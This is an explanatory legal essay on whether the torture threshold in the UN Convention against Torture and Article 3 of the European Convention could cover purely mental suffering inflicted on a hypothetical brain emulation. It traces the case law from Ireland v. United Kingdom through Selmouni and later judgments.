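# The severity threshold for torture, applied to minds without bodies

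## What do human rights treaties mean by torture, and what is a mind without a body?

Torture is the gravest of several kinds of ill-treatment that international human rights law forbids states ever to inflict on anyone. Cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment are also unlawful, but in some respects they carry lighter consequences. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states, distinguishes torture from these mainly by how severe the suffering was. Judges developed that test for prisoners with bodies. No emulation of a human being exists yet, but a whole brain emulation would be software that reproduces the working of one particular person's brain. It would have no body to injure, so a court that applied the test to it might have only mental suffering to consider.

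Suppose a security service holds the emulation of a courier and wants a name from it. Until now the emulated mind has lived in a simulated room with a window, a radio and someone to talk to. The officers switch all of this off. They leave the prisoner in silence and darkness, with only a channel for giving the name, and tell it that they will restore the room once it does. After what feels to the prisoner like eleven days, it gives them the name. Is this torture or something less?

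A research guide from Northeastern University School of Law reproduces a list of common psychological forms of "torture and ill-treatment". Isolation comes first, ahead of threats, humiliation and mock executions. But the list doesn't separate torture from ill-treatment, so we need the treaties to decide which category the courier's treatment belongs to.

### The treaty texts

Most lawyers start from the definition of torture in a United Nations treaty that has been in force since 1987. It is in Article 1 of the *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984). The definition has several elements, and an act is torture only if all of them are present.

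Torture requires "severe" pain or suffering, which may be "physical or mental". Somebody must inflict it intentionally, on a person, and for a purpose. The article lists getting information or a confession, punishment, intimidation, coercion, and any reason based on discrimination, but it introduces them with "such purposes as", so the list is not closed. A public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, must carry out the act, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. Pain that comes only from lawful sanctions does not count, so an ordinary prison sentence is not torture, however much the prisoner suffers from it.

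The courier's case easily fits most of this definition, since the officers acted deliberately, for a state, to get information. The suffering may be "physical or mental", so mental suffering can be enough, and the definition requires neither an injury nor a body. "Severe" is harder to apply because Article 1 gives no scale, minimum duration or list of qualifying methods.

Article 16 of the same treaty requires states to prevent other cruel, inhuman or degrading acts that "do not amount to torture as defined in article 1". Like Article 1, it covers only acts with official involvement, but it does not mention purpose or intention. The treaty does not define "cruel", "inhuman" or "degrading".

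The European Convention on Human Rights is older and much terser. Article 3 is a single sentence, which Mavronicola (2026) calls "pithy and potent" in *Symposium Introduction*. It forbids subjecting anyone "to torture or to inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" but defines none of these terms. The Strasbourg judges have had to supply their own definitions, and they have borrowed from the UN treaty, notably the idea that torture has a purpose.

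### Two lines

Their case law contains two separate lines, and it is easy to run them together because both concern severity.

The lower line is the minimum level of severity, and treatment that falls below it does not breach Article 3. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a staff digest that does not bind the judges, whether treatment reaches this level depends on how long it lasted, its physical or mental effects and, in some cases, the victim's sex, age and state of health. The judges may also weigh the purpose of the treatment, its context and the victim's vulnerability. The threshold is low for people in custody, because any conduct by officers that diminishes a detainee's human dignity is a violation. If the courier is a person in custody, the officers have almost certainly crossed this line.

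Governments still dispute where the line should be. Webster (2026) notes in *Has the interpretation of degrading treatment and punishment in Article 3 ECHR* that in the spring of 2026, before a planned declaration on migration cases, some states questioned the scope of inhuman and degrading treatment under Article 3.

The upper line is the torture threshold, which separates torture from other ill-treatment. The Court describes torture as "deliberate inhuman treatment causing very serious and cruel suffering", a formula from *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978). In that case, it held that five interrogation techniques, including hooding and continuous noise, were inhuman but were not torture. "Very serious and cruel" is hardly more exact than "severe". The Committee against Torture, the ten independent experts who monitor the UN treaty, acknowledges in its *General comment No. 2* (2007)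 that the threshold between ill-treatment and torture is "often not clear" in practice.

### What the word "torture" changes

The European Convention forbids both torture and lesser ill-treatment outright. No emergency, not even one that threatens the life of the nation, permits a state to depart from any part of Article 3. Article 2 of the UN treaty rules out war, political instability and every other emergency as a justification "of torture", but does not mention lesser ill-treatment. The Committee against Torture nevertheless considers the ban on ill-treatment equally absolute in emergencies.

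Under the European Convention on Human Rights, torture differs from inhuman or degrading treatment largely in name. The European Court of Human Rights says the Convention's drafters kept torture separate to attach a "special stigma" to it. The state's other duties under Article 3, which are to have protective laws, shield people from known risks and investigate credible complaints, also cover inhuman and degrading treatment.

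Under the UN treaty, much more depends on whether treatment is classed as torture, at least as the treaty is worded. Article 16 extends some of the treaty's duties to other ill-treatment, naming Articles 10 to 13 "in particular". The remaining articles refer only to torture.

| Article | What the state must do | Does the wording reach other ill-treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Send nobody to a country where they would be in danger of it | No |
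| 4 | Make it a crime, with penalties that match its gravity | No |
| 5–8 | Establish jurisdiction over suspects; extradite them or submit the case for prosecution | No |
| 9 | Help other states with their prosecutions | No |
| 10–11 | Train officials; keep interrogation and custody rules under review | Yes |
| 12–13 | Investigate promptly and impartially; hear complaints | Yes |
| 14 | Give victims redress, compensation and rehabilitation | No |
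| 15 | Keep statements obtained by it out of evidence | No |

*Jurisprudence of the CAT Committee* (2006), part of a handbook from the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT), gives the example of universal jurisdiction, which applies only to torture. Universal jurisdiction is the power to try a suspect whose only link with the country is being found there.

A year later, the Committee against Torture took a broader view in a general comment. It reads "in particular" as leaving the list open and considers Articles 3 to 15 obligatory for both torture and ill-treatment, which would make every entry in the table's right-hand column "yes". But a general comment can only interpret a treaty, not amend it, and the wording supports governments that prefer the narrower reading. The distinction between torture and ill-treatment still matters on the Committee's view. In the same comment, it considers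 it a violation of the treaty to prosecute conduct only as ill-treatment when the elements of torture are present, reasoning that naming the crime alerts everyone to its special gravity.

If the courier's eleven days were torture, no court may use the name it gave as evidence, except against the officers. If one of the officers moves abroad, the new country must extradite that officer or pass the case to its own prosecutors. The courier also has an enforceable right to compensation and to "as full rehabilitation as possible", though it is unclear what rehabilitation would involve for software. If the eleven days were inhuman treatment but not torture, the treaty's wording guarantees only an investigation and a hearing for the complaint. The other protections depend on whether the state accepts the Committee's reading or has wider laws of its own.

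### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, by whatever means. An emulation must reach those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory in its own workings, or find that it was missing.

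If a program trained on the courier's letters printed a plea for the lights to come back on, the plea would be evidence of how the courier writes. An emulation would produce the plea through the same chain of causes as the courier's brain would have. The definition leaves open whether anything feels bad in the process.

The definition also doesn't settle how much of a body comes with the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list as unresolved whether a faithful emulation must cover the whole body and nervous system or only the brain. There are at least three cases, and the officers' switch has a different effect in each.

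With a full simulated body, software gives the emulated brain the signals it would have received from eyes, ears, skin, muscles and gut, as well as hormones, and turns the brain's commands into movement. A courier with such a body could have toothache, and officers could hurt it in ways that felt physical. When they put out the lights, it would be sitting in a dark cell, still able to feel the floor and its own pulse.

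An emulation with partial sensory input might see and hear but feel nothing from skin, stomach or lungs. Builders who wanted a mind to converse with might well stop there, since each extra sense takes more work. If such an emulation lost sight and hearing, it would lose nearly everything it can sense.

An emulation with no sensory input has only its own activity, without even a dark room around it. If the officers cut off input it used to have, they took away its access to a world. It is less obvious that anyone has done anything to an emulation that has always run without input.

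A mind without a body might still have bodily sensations. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's brain that had no body, and they produced feeding responses in it by activating its sugar-sensing neurons directly. Someone could presumably send pain signals to a bodiless human emulation in much the same way. A court could then debate whether to call the result physical pain. The purely mental case is harder for the law, so suppose the courier's captors send no such signals.

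### How far the technology has come

The field has progressed roughly as far as the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for a tiny worm and for the adult fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. No team had simultaneously recorded the individual activity of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain had run on large computer clusters, but only with much simplified neurons, to show that the hardware could handle the scale.

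In March 2026 the company Eon Systems put a fly-brain model into a simulated body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop in which the virtual world activates sensory neurons, a model of about 140,000 neurons responds, a few of its outputs steer a body with 87 joints, and the movement changes what the fly senses next. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. This is a case of partial input, because the fly has taste, smell and some touch, but its vision, which the company calls "decorative", has little influence on what it does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

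The company had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and other neuroscientists objected. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that a team led by Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington attached a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained it to walk. If a worm's nervous system can make a fly's body walk, then walking is weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the model was not a full copy.

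In September, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced a more complete map, covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). It contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games, and one person online worried that a fly was being tortured. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The first claim is well supported, because a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not their strength or timing, and most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Wiring data alone cannot establish the claim about consciousness.

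A human emulation is "likely a few decades away," according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. That forecast is uncertain. Better microscopes and AI-driven tracing have already cut the cost of mapping one neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

### What has to be granted

The courier's case tests the severity threshold only if every other element of Article 1 is already met, and meeting some of them requires generous assumptions. The largest is that the emulation is legally a person. Article 1 protects "a person", and the preamble to the United Nations treaty refers to the "human family", so a government could end the case at the first hearing by denying that software belongs to that family. We therefore assume that the law has settled this question in the courier's favour.

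We can also assume that the officers act for a state, that they mean to cause the suffering in order to get the name, and that no lawful sentence covers what they do. An officer might object that it was only a program. This objection might fail, because the Committee against Torture assesses intent and purpose objectively from the circumstances, without inquiring into the perpetrator's private motives, but it is simplest to set the objection aside.

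None of this implies that the courier suffers, because legal personhood is separate from the capacity to suffer. A limited company, for example, is a legal person, but nobody can torture one. Whether an emulated mind could suffer at all, let alone severely, needs a separate argument.

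## Why did the European Court hold in 1978 that the five techniques were not torture?

In August and October 1971, police in Northern Ireland interrogated fourteen men using a method that, as far as investigators could establish, did not physically injure them. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the Court, unanimously called the method torture. The Court accepted the Commission's account of what had happened to the men but disagreed that it was torture, so the two bodies differed mainly over what "torture" means.

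### Torture before the case

The Convention's drafters did not define torture. In September 1949, while European parliamentarians were discussing a human rights treaty, the British politician Cocks (1949), in *Use of torture by public authorities or individuals is a crime*, asked the Consultative Assembly of the Council of Europe to declare torture a crime against humanity. Under the motion, nothing could justify torture, not even the need for information that would save lives. The motion also recorded the Assembly's abhorrence of "mutilation or sterilisation or beating", all of which require a body. These were the obvious things to list four years after the war. But Cocks was the only signatory, and the motion did not limit torture to these acts, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters as a group had in mind.

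By 1969 the Commission had taken a wider view, accepting in the Greek case that torture could be non-physical, where officials cause anguish and stress without assaulting anybody. Scandinavian and other governments had brought that case against the military regime in Athens. The Commission followed the same approach in the Irish case a few years later. It defined inhuman treatment as treatment that deliberately caused severe suffering, "mental or physical", and torture as an aggravated form of it, so torture did not have to involve the prisoner's body.

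### The five techniques

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978) arose from mass arrests on 9 August 1971, when the authorities in Northern Ireland introduced internment, or detention without trial, against suspected members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The security forces selected twelve of those arrested that day, and two more in October, for "interrogation in depth" and held them for about a week at one or more secret centres. There, officers of the Royal Ulster Constabulary, Northern Ireland's police force, used five techniques on them in combination.

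| Technique | What the officers did | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-standing | Made the men stand for hours with legs apart and feet back, their weight mainly on fingers placed high on the wall | Two men spent 20 to 30 hours each at the wall, but perhaps not always in this position |
| Hooding | Put a dark bag over their heads, at first all the time except during questioning | How long the bag stayed on |
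| Noise | Held them in a room with a continuous loud hiss | How loud it was |
| Sleep deprivation | Kept them awake before questioning | For how long |
| Reduced diet | Gave them, according to a British inquiry, a round of bread and a pint of water every six hours | How hungry they went, and whether they refused food |

The English Intelligence Centre taught the five techniques to the police by word of mouth at a seminar in April 1971. The British government conceded that somebody at "high level" had authorised them, though nobody had put anything in writing. The interrogations identified 700 members of the IRA and established who was responsible for about 85 unexplained incidents.

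The Commission closely examined the cases of two men, whom it called T 6 and T 13. The police had used the techniques on both for four or possibly five days, with breaks of unknown length. The wall posture caused pain and exhaustion. Both men lost weight, and both developed acute psychiatric symptoms during the interrogation. T 6 also had bruises, some of which came from assaults by the security forces. T 13 claimed to have been beaten too, but the medical evidence cast doubt on any severe assault, so his treatment is the closest example in the case of the five techniques used alone.

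The lasting effects on the men are much less clear. The Commission could not establish how serious the psychiatric after-effects were in either man, and said only that it could not exclude after-effects in some of the whole group. CAJ (2021), a Belfast human rights group that supported later litigation, says that one of the fourteen, Sean McKenna, spent the rest of his life in a psychiatric hospital and died as a direct consequence of his treatment. This is the claimant's side of the story, and no court had tested it in 1978. If it is right, the Commission badly understated the harm the techniques could do.

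By the time the case reached the European Court, the British government no longer contested the Commission's finding that the five techniques were torture. It had abandoned the techniques in March 1972, paid each man between £10,000 and £25,000, and promised the Court that it would never reintroduce them as an aid to interrogation. It argued that the judges did not need to rule on uncontested findings. The judges ruled anyway, and their conclusion that the techniques were not torture was more favourable to the government than the Commission's finding.

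### From "intense suffering" to "not torture"

The court's reasoning is brief. In paragraph 162 the judges set out the minimum level of severity, which is the lower threshold, and said it depends on the circumstances of each case. In paragraph 167 they applied Article 3 to the five techniques.

The Court first held that the five techniques were inhuman treatment. The police had used them together, with premeditation and for hours at a stretch, causing "intense physical and mental suffering" and acute psychiatric disturbances during interrogation. The Court also found the techniques degrading, because they could arouse feelings of fear, anguish and inferiority in the men, humiliate them and possibly break their resistance.

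The judges then held that the distinction between torture and inhuman treatment "derives principally from a difference in the intensity of the suffering inflicted". They reasoned that the Convention's drafters must have used separate terms to reserve the "special stigma" of torture for the worst suffering. They also cited a 1975 United Nations resolution that described torture as an "aggravated and deliberate form" of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

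The Court accepted that the police had used the techniques systematically and to extract confessions and information, but held that the men's suffering lacked the "particular intensity and cruelty" that the word torture implies. It held by sixteen votes to one that the police had inflicted inhuman and degrading treatment, and by thirteen votes to four that this was not torture.

The majority seems to have set a very high bar for torture, for physical as well as mental suffering. The same judgment covered Palace Barracks, an army camp outside Belfast where police kicked and beat detainees in the autumn of 1971. One man's injuries were "massive", and he spent three weeks in a prison hospital wing. The Court classed this too as inhuman treatment, and held by fourteen votes to three that it was not torture. It is therefore unlikely that the majority took the suffering caused by the five techniques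 lightly because so much of it was mental.

### A line without a scale

In the Commission's terms, "severe" suffering makes treatment inhuman. The Court described the suffering of the fourteen men as "intense" and reserved torture for suffering that is "very serious and cruel". These adjectives don't show how close the men's treatment came to torture, or whether another two days at the wall would have made it torture. The judges had just listed factors for the lower threshold, such as duration and the victim's health, and could have applied them to the higher one. They didn't say whether four or five days was too short, whether the psychiatric symptoms were too mild, or whether the absence of injury counted against a finding of torture.

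The reference to "cruelty" adds to the problem, because cruelty ordinarily describes what somebody does to a prisoner, whereas intensity describes what he feels. The majority seems to have required both, without explaining what cruelty added or why a planned programme of hooding, noise and sleeplessness lacked it.

Judges on both sides found the Court's explanation thin. Judge Evrigenis, who thought the techniques were torture, could find hardly any difference between the Court's definition and the Commission's. The Commission had defined torture as an aggravated form of treatment that causes severe suffering, and the Court as treatment that causes very serious and cruel suffering. The Court had simply placed the line "very high up on the scale". Judge Fitzmaurice, who thought the techniques were not torture, called the Court's observations "sparse" and added several pages of his own.

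The UN resolution does not give the majority much support either. Judge Zekia pointed out that the same article begins by defining torture as the intentional infliction of "severe" pain or suffering, physical or mental, with no stronger adjective. The majority relied on the later phrase about an aggravated form and did not discuss the definition. Read as a whole, the article supports the Commission's view at least as well as the majority's.

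The Commission had heard a hundred witnesses over the whole case, while the Court had heard none. Zekia thought that whether inhuman treatment amounted to torture was a question of fact for the body that had conducted the inquiry, and he saw no reason to overturn a unanimous finding that neither government disputed. He also treated the compensation as evidence of how much the men had suffered, but this argument is weak, because governments settle claims for many reasons. His argument for deferring to the Commission is better, but it works only if both bodies applied the same threshold for torture, and Fitzmaurice was surely right that the Court was entitled to decide for itself what "torture" means.

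### Can torture work through the mind alone?

The majority discussed physical and mental suffering together. They did not say that torture has to be physical, but they never asked whether the mental suffering would have been enough without the aching arms and hunger. For a prisoner with no body, this is the most important question the judgment leaves open, and the four judges who would have found torture did more to answer it.

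Evrigenis went furthest, arguing that the majority had in mind methods that modern oppressors had already abandoned. He wrote that torture "no longer presupposes violence" and could use techniques developed in laboratories to break up a prisoner's personality, shatter his mental balance and crush his will. The suffering would have little in common with conventional pain. He wanted a definition that would cover "technologically sophisticated torture". He was thinking of the 1970s, but nothing in his description depends on the victim having a body.

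Judge O'Donoghue, who had investigated the Greek case and visited the detention building in Athens, made the same point. He said that torture need not involve a mediaeval dungeon with a rack and thumbscrews, and that it could be inflicted "in the mental sphere". He did not say how severe mental suffering would have to be to count as torture.

Zekia offers only uncertain support for the view that purely mental suffering can be torture. He thought torture could consist of "physical and/or mental" suffering, which on its face includes purely mental cases. But in his example of such a case, interrogators put a nursing mother in one room and her hungry baby in the next, where she can hear it screaming for hours. Neither is assaulted, and Zekia called the treatment of both inhuman, not torture. In his example of torture, officers beat an elderly, sick man to the floor and then dragged and kicked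 him for hours.

All three would have been open to an argument that the courier's captors tortured it. None had to decide such a case, because the fourteen men also suffered physically.

### Should intensity be the test at all?

Judge Matscher dissented for a different reason. He accepted that torture requires suffering of a certain severity, but denied that it is simply a higher degree of inhuman treatment. He thought its distinguishing feature was the systematic, calculated and prolonged use of suffering, for instance to extract information or break a person's will. He considered intensity secondary, and thought that the more refined the method, the less acute the pain has to be to work. He called the five techniques a "typical example" of torture. On his account, an outburst of brutality might hurt far more than they did without being torture. Matscher's approach overlaps with the view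 that purpose separates torture from other ill-treatment, although for him the method mattered as much as the aim.

This would make the courier's case much easier to prove. The officers planned the isolation and kept it up for what felt to the courier like eleven days, to break its will. A court following Matscher would still have to find real suffering, but it could spend less time comparing that suffering with the pain of a beating.

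Fitzmaurice was the only judge to write in defence of a high threshold for torture, and he set it higher than anyone else. He was also the only judge who voted against calling the five techniques inhuman. He thought they were harsh and wrong, but that they caused something closer to strain, aches and fatigue than to intense suffering. He considered torture different in kind, and asked what word would be left for tearing out fingernails, slow impalement or roasting a man over an electric grid if the five techniques were also called torture.

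He fairly pointed out that nobody knew how long the men had gone without sleep, how loud the noise was or exactly how they had stood at the wall, where small changes in posture could make a great difference. But this uncertainty counts against any confident ranking of their suffering, including his own. He was willing to attribute the acute psychiatric symptoms largely to the ordinary strain of a hostile interrogation, and he offered no medical evidence for that.

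The worry about diluting the word is more serious, since applying it too widely weakens its stigma. Still, the law routinely puts unequal acts under one heading. A quick murder and a slow one are both murder, and a judge can reflect the difference in the sentence. Evrigenis had a further answer, based on the drafting. The drafters added "inhuman or degrading treatment" to protect people from more things. It would be odd if that addition had narrowed the meaning of "torture", so that some acts a one-word ban would have covered as torture now counted as something less. This is a good argument against using the lesser categories to raise the threshold for torture, though it does not show where that threshold should be.

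Fitzmaurice's examples of torture all destroy part of a body, and he appealed to readers able to imagine such treatment "in their own flesh and sinews". He thought that terrorising a man by shutting him in a blacked-out cell with starving rats would clearly be inhuman, but added in a footnote that calling it torture would misapply the term. If torture differs in kind from other ill-treatment, and the difference is agony of the flesh, then captors could hardly torture a mind without a body unless they fed it signals of physical pain. The majority did not adopt this view. It spoke of a difference in intensity, which leaves room for mental suffering to count as torture if it is severe enough.

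A lawyer for the officers could still make good use of the 1978 judgment. The fourteen men endured darkness under the hood, noise that cut them off from other people, hunger, exhaustion and pain. The lawyer could argue that if this was not torture, the courier's darkness and silence were not either. The courier's lawyer could answer that the courier's isolation was far more complete and, at least as the courier experienced it, lasted longer, and that the Court never ranked total isolation below the five techniques. The judgment has no scale for comparing the two, so neither lawyer could prove their case from it alone.

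### Attempts to change the verdict

The finding was questioned again after the Irish broadcaster RTÉ made a documentary about the case. According to RTÉ, a majority of the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal accepted in 2019 that archive documents showed the British government had readily admitted "high level" authorisation because it wanted to avoid a detailed inquiry. The documents also showed that it opposed hearing witnesses on the techniques because their evidence might have exposed cabinet ministers. Some of the gaps in the 1978 evidence may therefore have suited the government, which later benefited from them.

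After the documentary, Ireland asked the European Court to revise its judgment by replacing the finding of inhuman and degrading treatment with one of torture. The Court refused in March 2018 by six votes to one, with Judge Síofra O'Leary dissenting. Its rules permit revision only where a party discovers a fact that was unknown at the time and might have had a decisive influence on the outcome. Ireland relied partly on documents which, it argued, showed that a psychiatrist called by the British government had misled the Commission about how lasting the effects were. The majority did not think the documents established this. It also found nothing in the 1978 judgment to indicate that proof of severe long-term effects would, by itself, have led to a finding of torture.

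The second of those reasons shows the problem with a threshold that has no scale. The judges of 1978 had not explained which facts kept the five techniques below the threshold, so Ireland could not easily prove that any particular new fact would have put them above it. When the Court refused, it was deciding whether to reopen an old case. It did not rule again that the techniques fall short of torture, or consider how it would classify the same treatment if it happened now.

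In 2021 the UK Supreme Court came closer to that question in a case about the police's 2014 decision that there was not enough evidence to investigate whether the British government had authorised torture. UK Human Rights Blog's *One date to rule them all* (2022) reports that the judges accepted that the security forces had been involved in practices "which would today be recognised as torture". All seven also endorsed Lord Hoffmann's remark in an earlier case that the Strasbourg judges "delicately refrained" from using the word. Hoffmann was hinting that they had been tactful towards the United Kingdom. Tact may have played a part, but the evidence for it is thin. The same government was responsible for the five techniques and the treatment at Palace Barracks, so the Palace Barracks ruling fits a uniformly high standard just as well as a wish to spare that government.

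The Supreme Court's comment did not decide its case, which depended on how the European Court had classed the treatment in 1978. The judges considered the standards of 2021 "strictly irrelevant". The comment is still well founded as a prediction, because the European Court said in *Selmouni v. France* (1999) that it might in future class as torture acts it had previously called only inhuman.

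## How far has the European Court lowered the threshold since Selmouni v France?

The European Court of Human Rights first held that a state had tortured someone in *Aksoy v. Turkey*, in December 1996, nearly nineteen years after the Irish case. Security forces in south-east Turkey had detained Zeki Aksoy on suspicion of helping Kurdish militants. They stripped him, tied his arms behind his back and hung him up by them. The judges reasoned that this must have been deliberate because it takes preparation and effort, and that the aim was apparently to get admissions or information. It caused him pain at the time and temporarily paralysed both his arms.

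*Aydın v. Turkey* followed nine months later. Şükran Aydın was seventeen when gendarmes held her for three days. They kept her blindfolded, beat her, paraded her naked, and spun her in a tyre while spraying her with high-pressure water. One of them raped her. The Court held that this was torture, and that either the rape or the other treatment would have been enough on its own. In describing the other treatment, it gave weight to her disorientation and her dread of what would come next, but she was also beaten, so the case does not show that fear alone would have been enough.

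Neither judgment needed a lower threshold than the one the Court had set in 1978. Hanging a man by his arms until he loses the use of them would probably have counted as "very serious and cruel" suffering then too. Selmouni, which arose from events at a police station outside Paris, was the harder case.

### What happened to Ahmed Selmouni

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Selmouni v. France* (1999) concerned a Dutch and Moroccan national whom French police arrested on 25 November 1991 in a heroin investigation. They held him in Bobigny for about three days. He denied any part in drug trafficking. Selmouni said that officers punched him, kicked him and hit him with something like a baseball bat. He said they also dragged him by the hair, made him run along a corridor while they tripped him, and forced him to kneel in front of a young woman, telling her she was going to "hear somebody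 sing". By his account, one officer exposed himself and urinated on him, and others threatened him with a blowlamp and then a syringe.

Several doctors saw him during those days and recorded bruises. On 7 December a forensic expert appointed by the investigating judge listed more than twenty separate groups of injuries, from his face to his feet. The expert later wrote that the injuries had "no serious features" and made him unfit for work for five days.

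Selmouni also said that an officer had raped him with a truncheon. He first told investigators this a year later, when medical evidence could no longer confirm or refute it, and the Court found the allegation unproven. It also did not accept that the police had damaged his eyesight. France did not contest the rest of his account, and the Court treated it as established.

France's main argument on the merits was that Selmouni's treatment was not torture. It cited the expert's mild conclusion and earlier judgments, above all *Ireland v. United Kingdom*, but also *Tomasi v. France*, in which the Court had called police beatings inhuman and degrading in 1992. The Court had not called the five techniques or Tomasi's beating torture, so France could reasonably ask why Selmouni's treatment was different.

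### How the Court answered France

The judges started from the 1978 formula, "very serious and cruel suffering". They then applied each element of the definition in Article 1 of the UN Convention against Torture, which did not exist when the Court decided the Irish case. Selmouni had suffered physical pain and, "undoubtedly", mental pain. On-duty police officers had inflicted it intentionally, partly to make him confess. The judges still had to decide whether the suffering was "severe".

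In paragraph 100 of *Selmouni*, the Court held that the severity required for torture is relative. It depends on the same factors as the minimum severity required under Article 3, such as how long the treatment lasted. The Court had not applied these factors to the torture threshold in 1978. It has done so since *Selmouni*, but has never said how much of each is needed to reach that threshold.

In paragraph 101 of Selmouni, the Court explained why it could depart from its precedents. The Convention is a "living instrument", to be read in the light of present-day conditions, so acts that the Court had once classed as inhuman and degrading "could be classified differently in future". The Court reasoned that the standard of human rights protection was rising, which "inevitably requires greater firmness" in assessing breaches.

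Applying the test, the Court noted the number and force of the blows and said that such blows would cause anybody substantial pain, whatever their state of health. It found the humiliations and threats "heinous and humiliating for anyone". The violence had gone on over several days of questioning, so one outburst of temper could not explain it. The Court found that the physical and mental violence, taken as a whole, had caused "severe" suffering and was "particularly serious and cruel". It unanimously called this torture and awarded Selmouni 500,000 francs.

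The Court called the treatment torture because of both its purpose and its severity. After establishing that the officers intended to extract a confession, the judges said that severity remained to be decided, and they spent the rest of their reasoning on it. *New Court, New Thresholds, New Obligations* (Yildiz, 2023) gives only the intention as the Court's reason.

### The same words, different facts

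Ezgi Yildiz has traced the idea of the Convention as a living instrument back to *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom*. The Court decided that case in April 1978, three months after *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, and held that the corporal punishment of a fifteen-year-old boy violated Article 3 even though it had done him no serious or lasting physical harm. In *Interpretative evolution of the norm prohibiting torture and inhuman or degrading treatment*, Yildiz (2022) points out that British delegates had objected in 1949 to a text condemning beating because corporal punishment still existed in the United Kingdom. *Tyrer* lowered the threshold for a violation of Article 3, and the Court later used the same idea in *Selmouni* to lower the threshold for torture.

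Since paragraph 101, a wider range of facts has counted as torture, though the words of the test are the same. The Court still requires suffering that is severe, or very serious and cruel, and still treats torture as worse than inhuman treatment. The best comparison for Selmouni is with the men whom police beat at Palace Barracks in 1971, one of whom spent three weeks in a prison hospital wing. In 1978 the Court called their treatment inhuman. Selmouni's injuries kept him from work for five days, and the Court called his treatment torture. The comparison is imperfect because he also endured sexual humiliation and threats of burning, but it is hard to believe that the judges of 1978 would have reached that finding.

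Paragraph 101 is also more limited than people sometimes suggest. The judges wrote that "certain acts" could be classified differently, without naming any. They did not say that the five techniques were torture. They also asserted that standards had risen, but in support they cited only earlier judgments in which the Court had said that the Convention must keep up with the times.

### Force-feeding, and a slap

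The clearest later change in the torture threshold came in *Nevmerzhitsky v. Ukraine* (2005). Prison staff had force-fed a detainee on hunger strike. Ukrainian rules provided for equipment including handcuffs, a device to hold the mouth open and a rubber tube. The government couldn't show that the feeding was medically necessary, and the Court called it torture.

Yildiz thinks this relaxed the test, because the staff were not seeking a confession and the Court relied on the severity of the treatment without deciding whether they meant to cause suffering. A judge of the Court told her in an interview that clear intention will always be decisive, but that where it is hard to prove, the outcome will depend on severity. That is useful evidence of how at least one judge understood the case, but the UN definition also lists coercion among the purposes of torture, and force-feeding a hunger striker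 is an obvious way to coerce him. The Court could probably have found a purpose if it had looked for one, so *Nevmerzhitsky* is weaker authority for dropping the purpose requirement than it first appears.

The threshold for inhuman or degrading treatment has fallen further than the threshold for torture. In 1981 the European Commission of Human Rights considered a complaint from a patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England. It accepted that his dormitory had been deplorably overcrowded and called conditions "extremely unsatisfactory", but found no violation. Twenty years later, in *Dougoz v. Greece*, the Court found a violation where a man had been detained for a long time in serious overcrowding with nowhere to sleep.

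*Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015) went further. Two brothers complained that police officers in Brussels had slapped each of them once in the face. A seven-judge chamber thought this too minor to breach Article 3, but the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, held by fourteen votes to three that the slaps were degrading. It reasoned that an officer who slaps a person under his control diminishes that person's dignity, and that it may be enough for the victim to feel humiliated in his own eyes. It did not require lasting harm. However, nobody suggested that a slap was torture, and lowering the minimum severity for a breach of Article 3 does not by itself lower the threshold for torture.

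The same caution applies to a more recent example. Housing Rights Watch's *M.V. and Others v. Belgium* (2026) summarizes a judgment from April about four asylum applicants who had to live on the streets for months, in winter and in constant fear for their safety, although Belgian courts had ordered the state to house them. According to ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, the Court held that these conditions exceeded the lower threshold of severity, the one for degrading treatment rather than torture.

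### The Grand Chamber in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights set out the current test in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. It repeated the 1978 formula almost word for word, citing the Irish judgment. It added the "purposive element" from the UN definition, which suggests that *Nevmerzhitsky* did not remove purpose from the general test. It also said that torture covers "both physical pain and mental suffering".

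The Court's Registry lists the judgment's findings on torture and inhuman treatment in a headnote that does not bind the judges. The Court found that Russia had tortured Ukrainian civilians and prisoners of war as a matter of coordinated state policy. It also found that the use of rape as a weapon of war was torture, and the American Society of International Law quotes the judges as calling it "an act of extreme atrocity". The suffering of people whose relatives Russian forces had abducted was inhuman treatment, as was the "continuing profound suffering" of the families of those killed when a missile brought down flight MH17.

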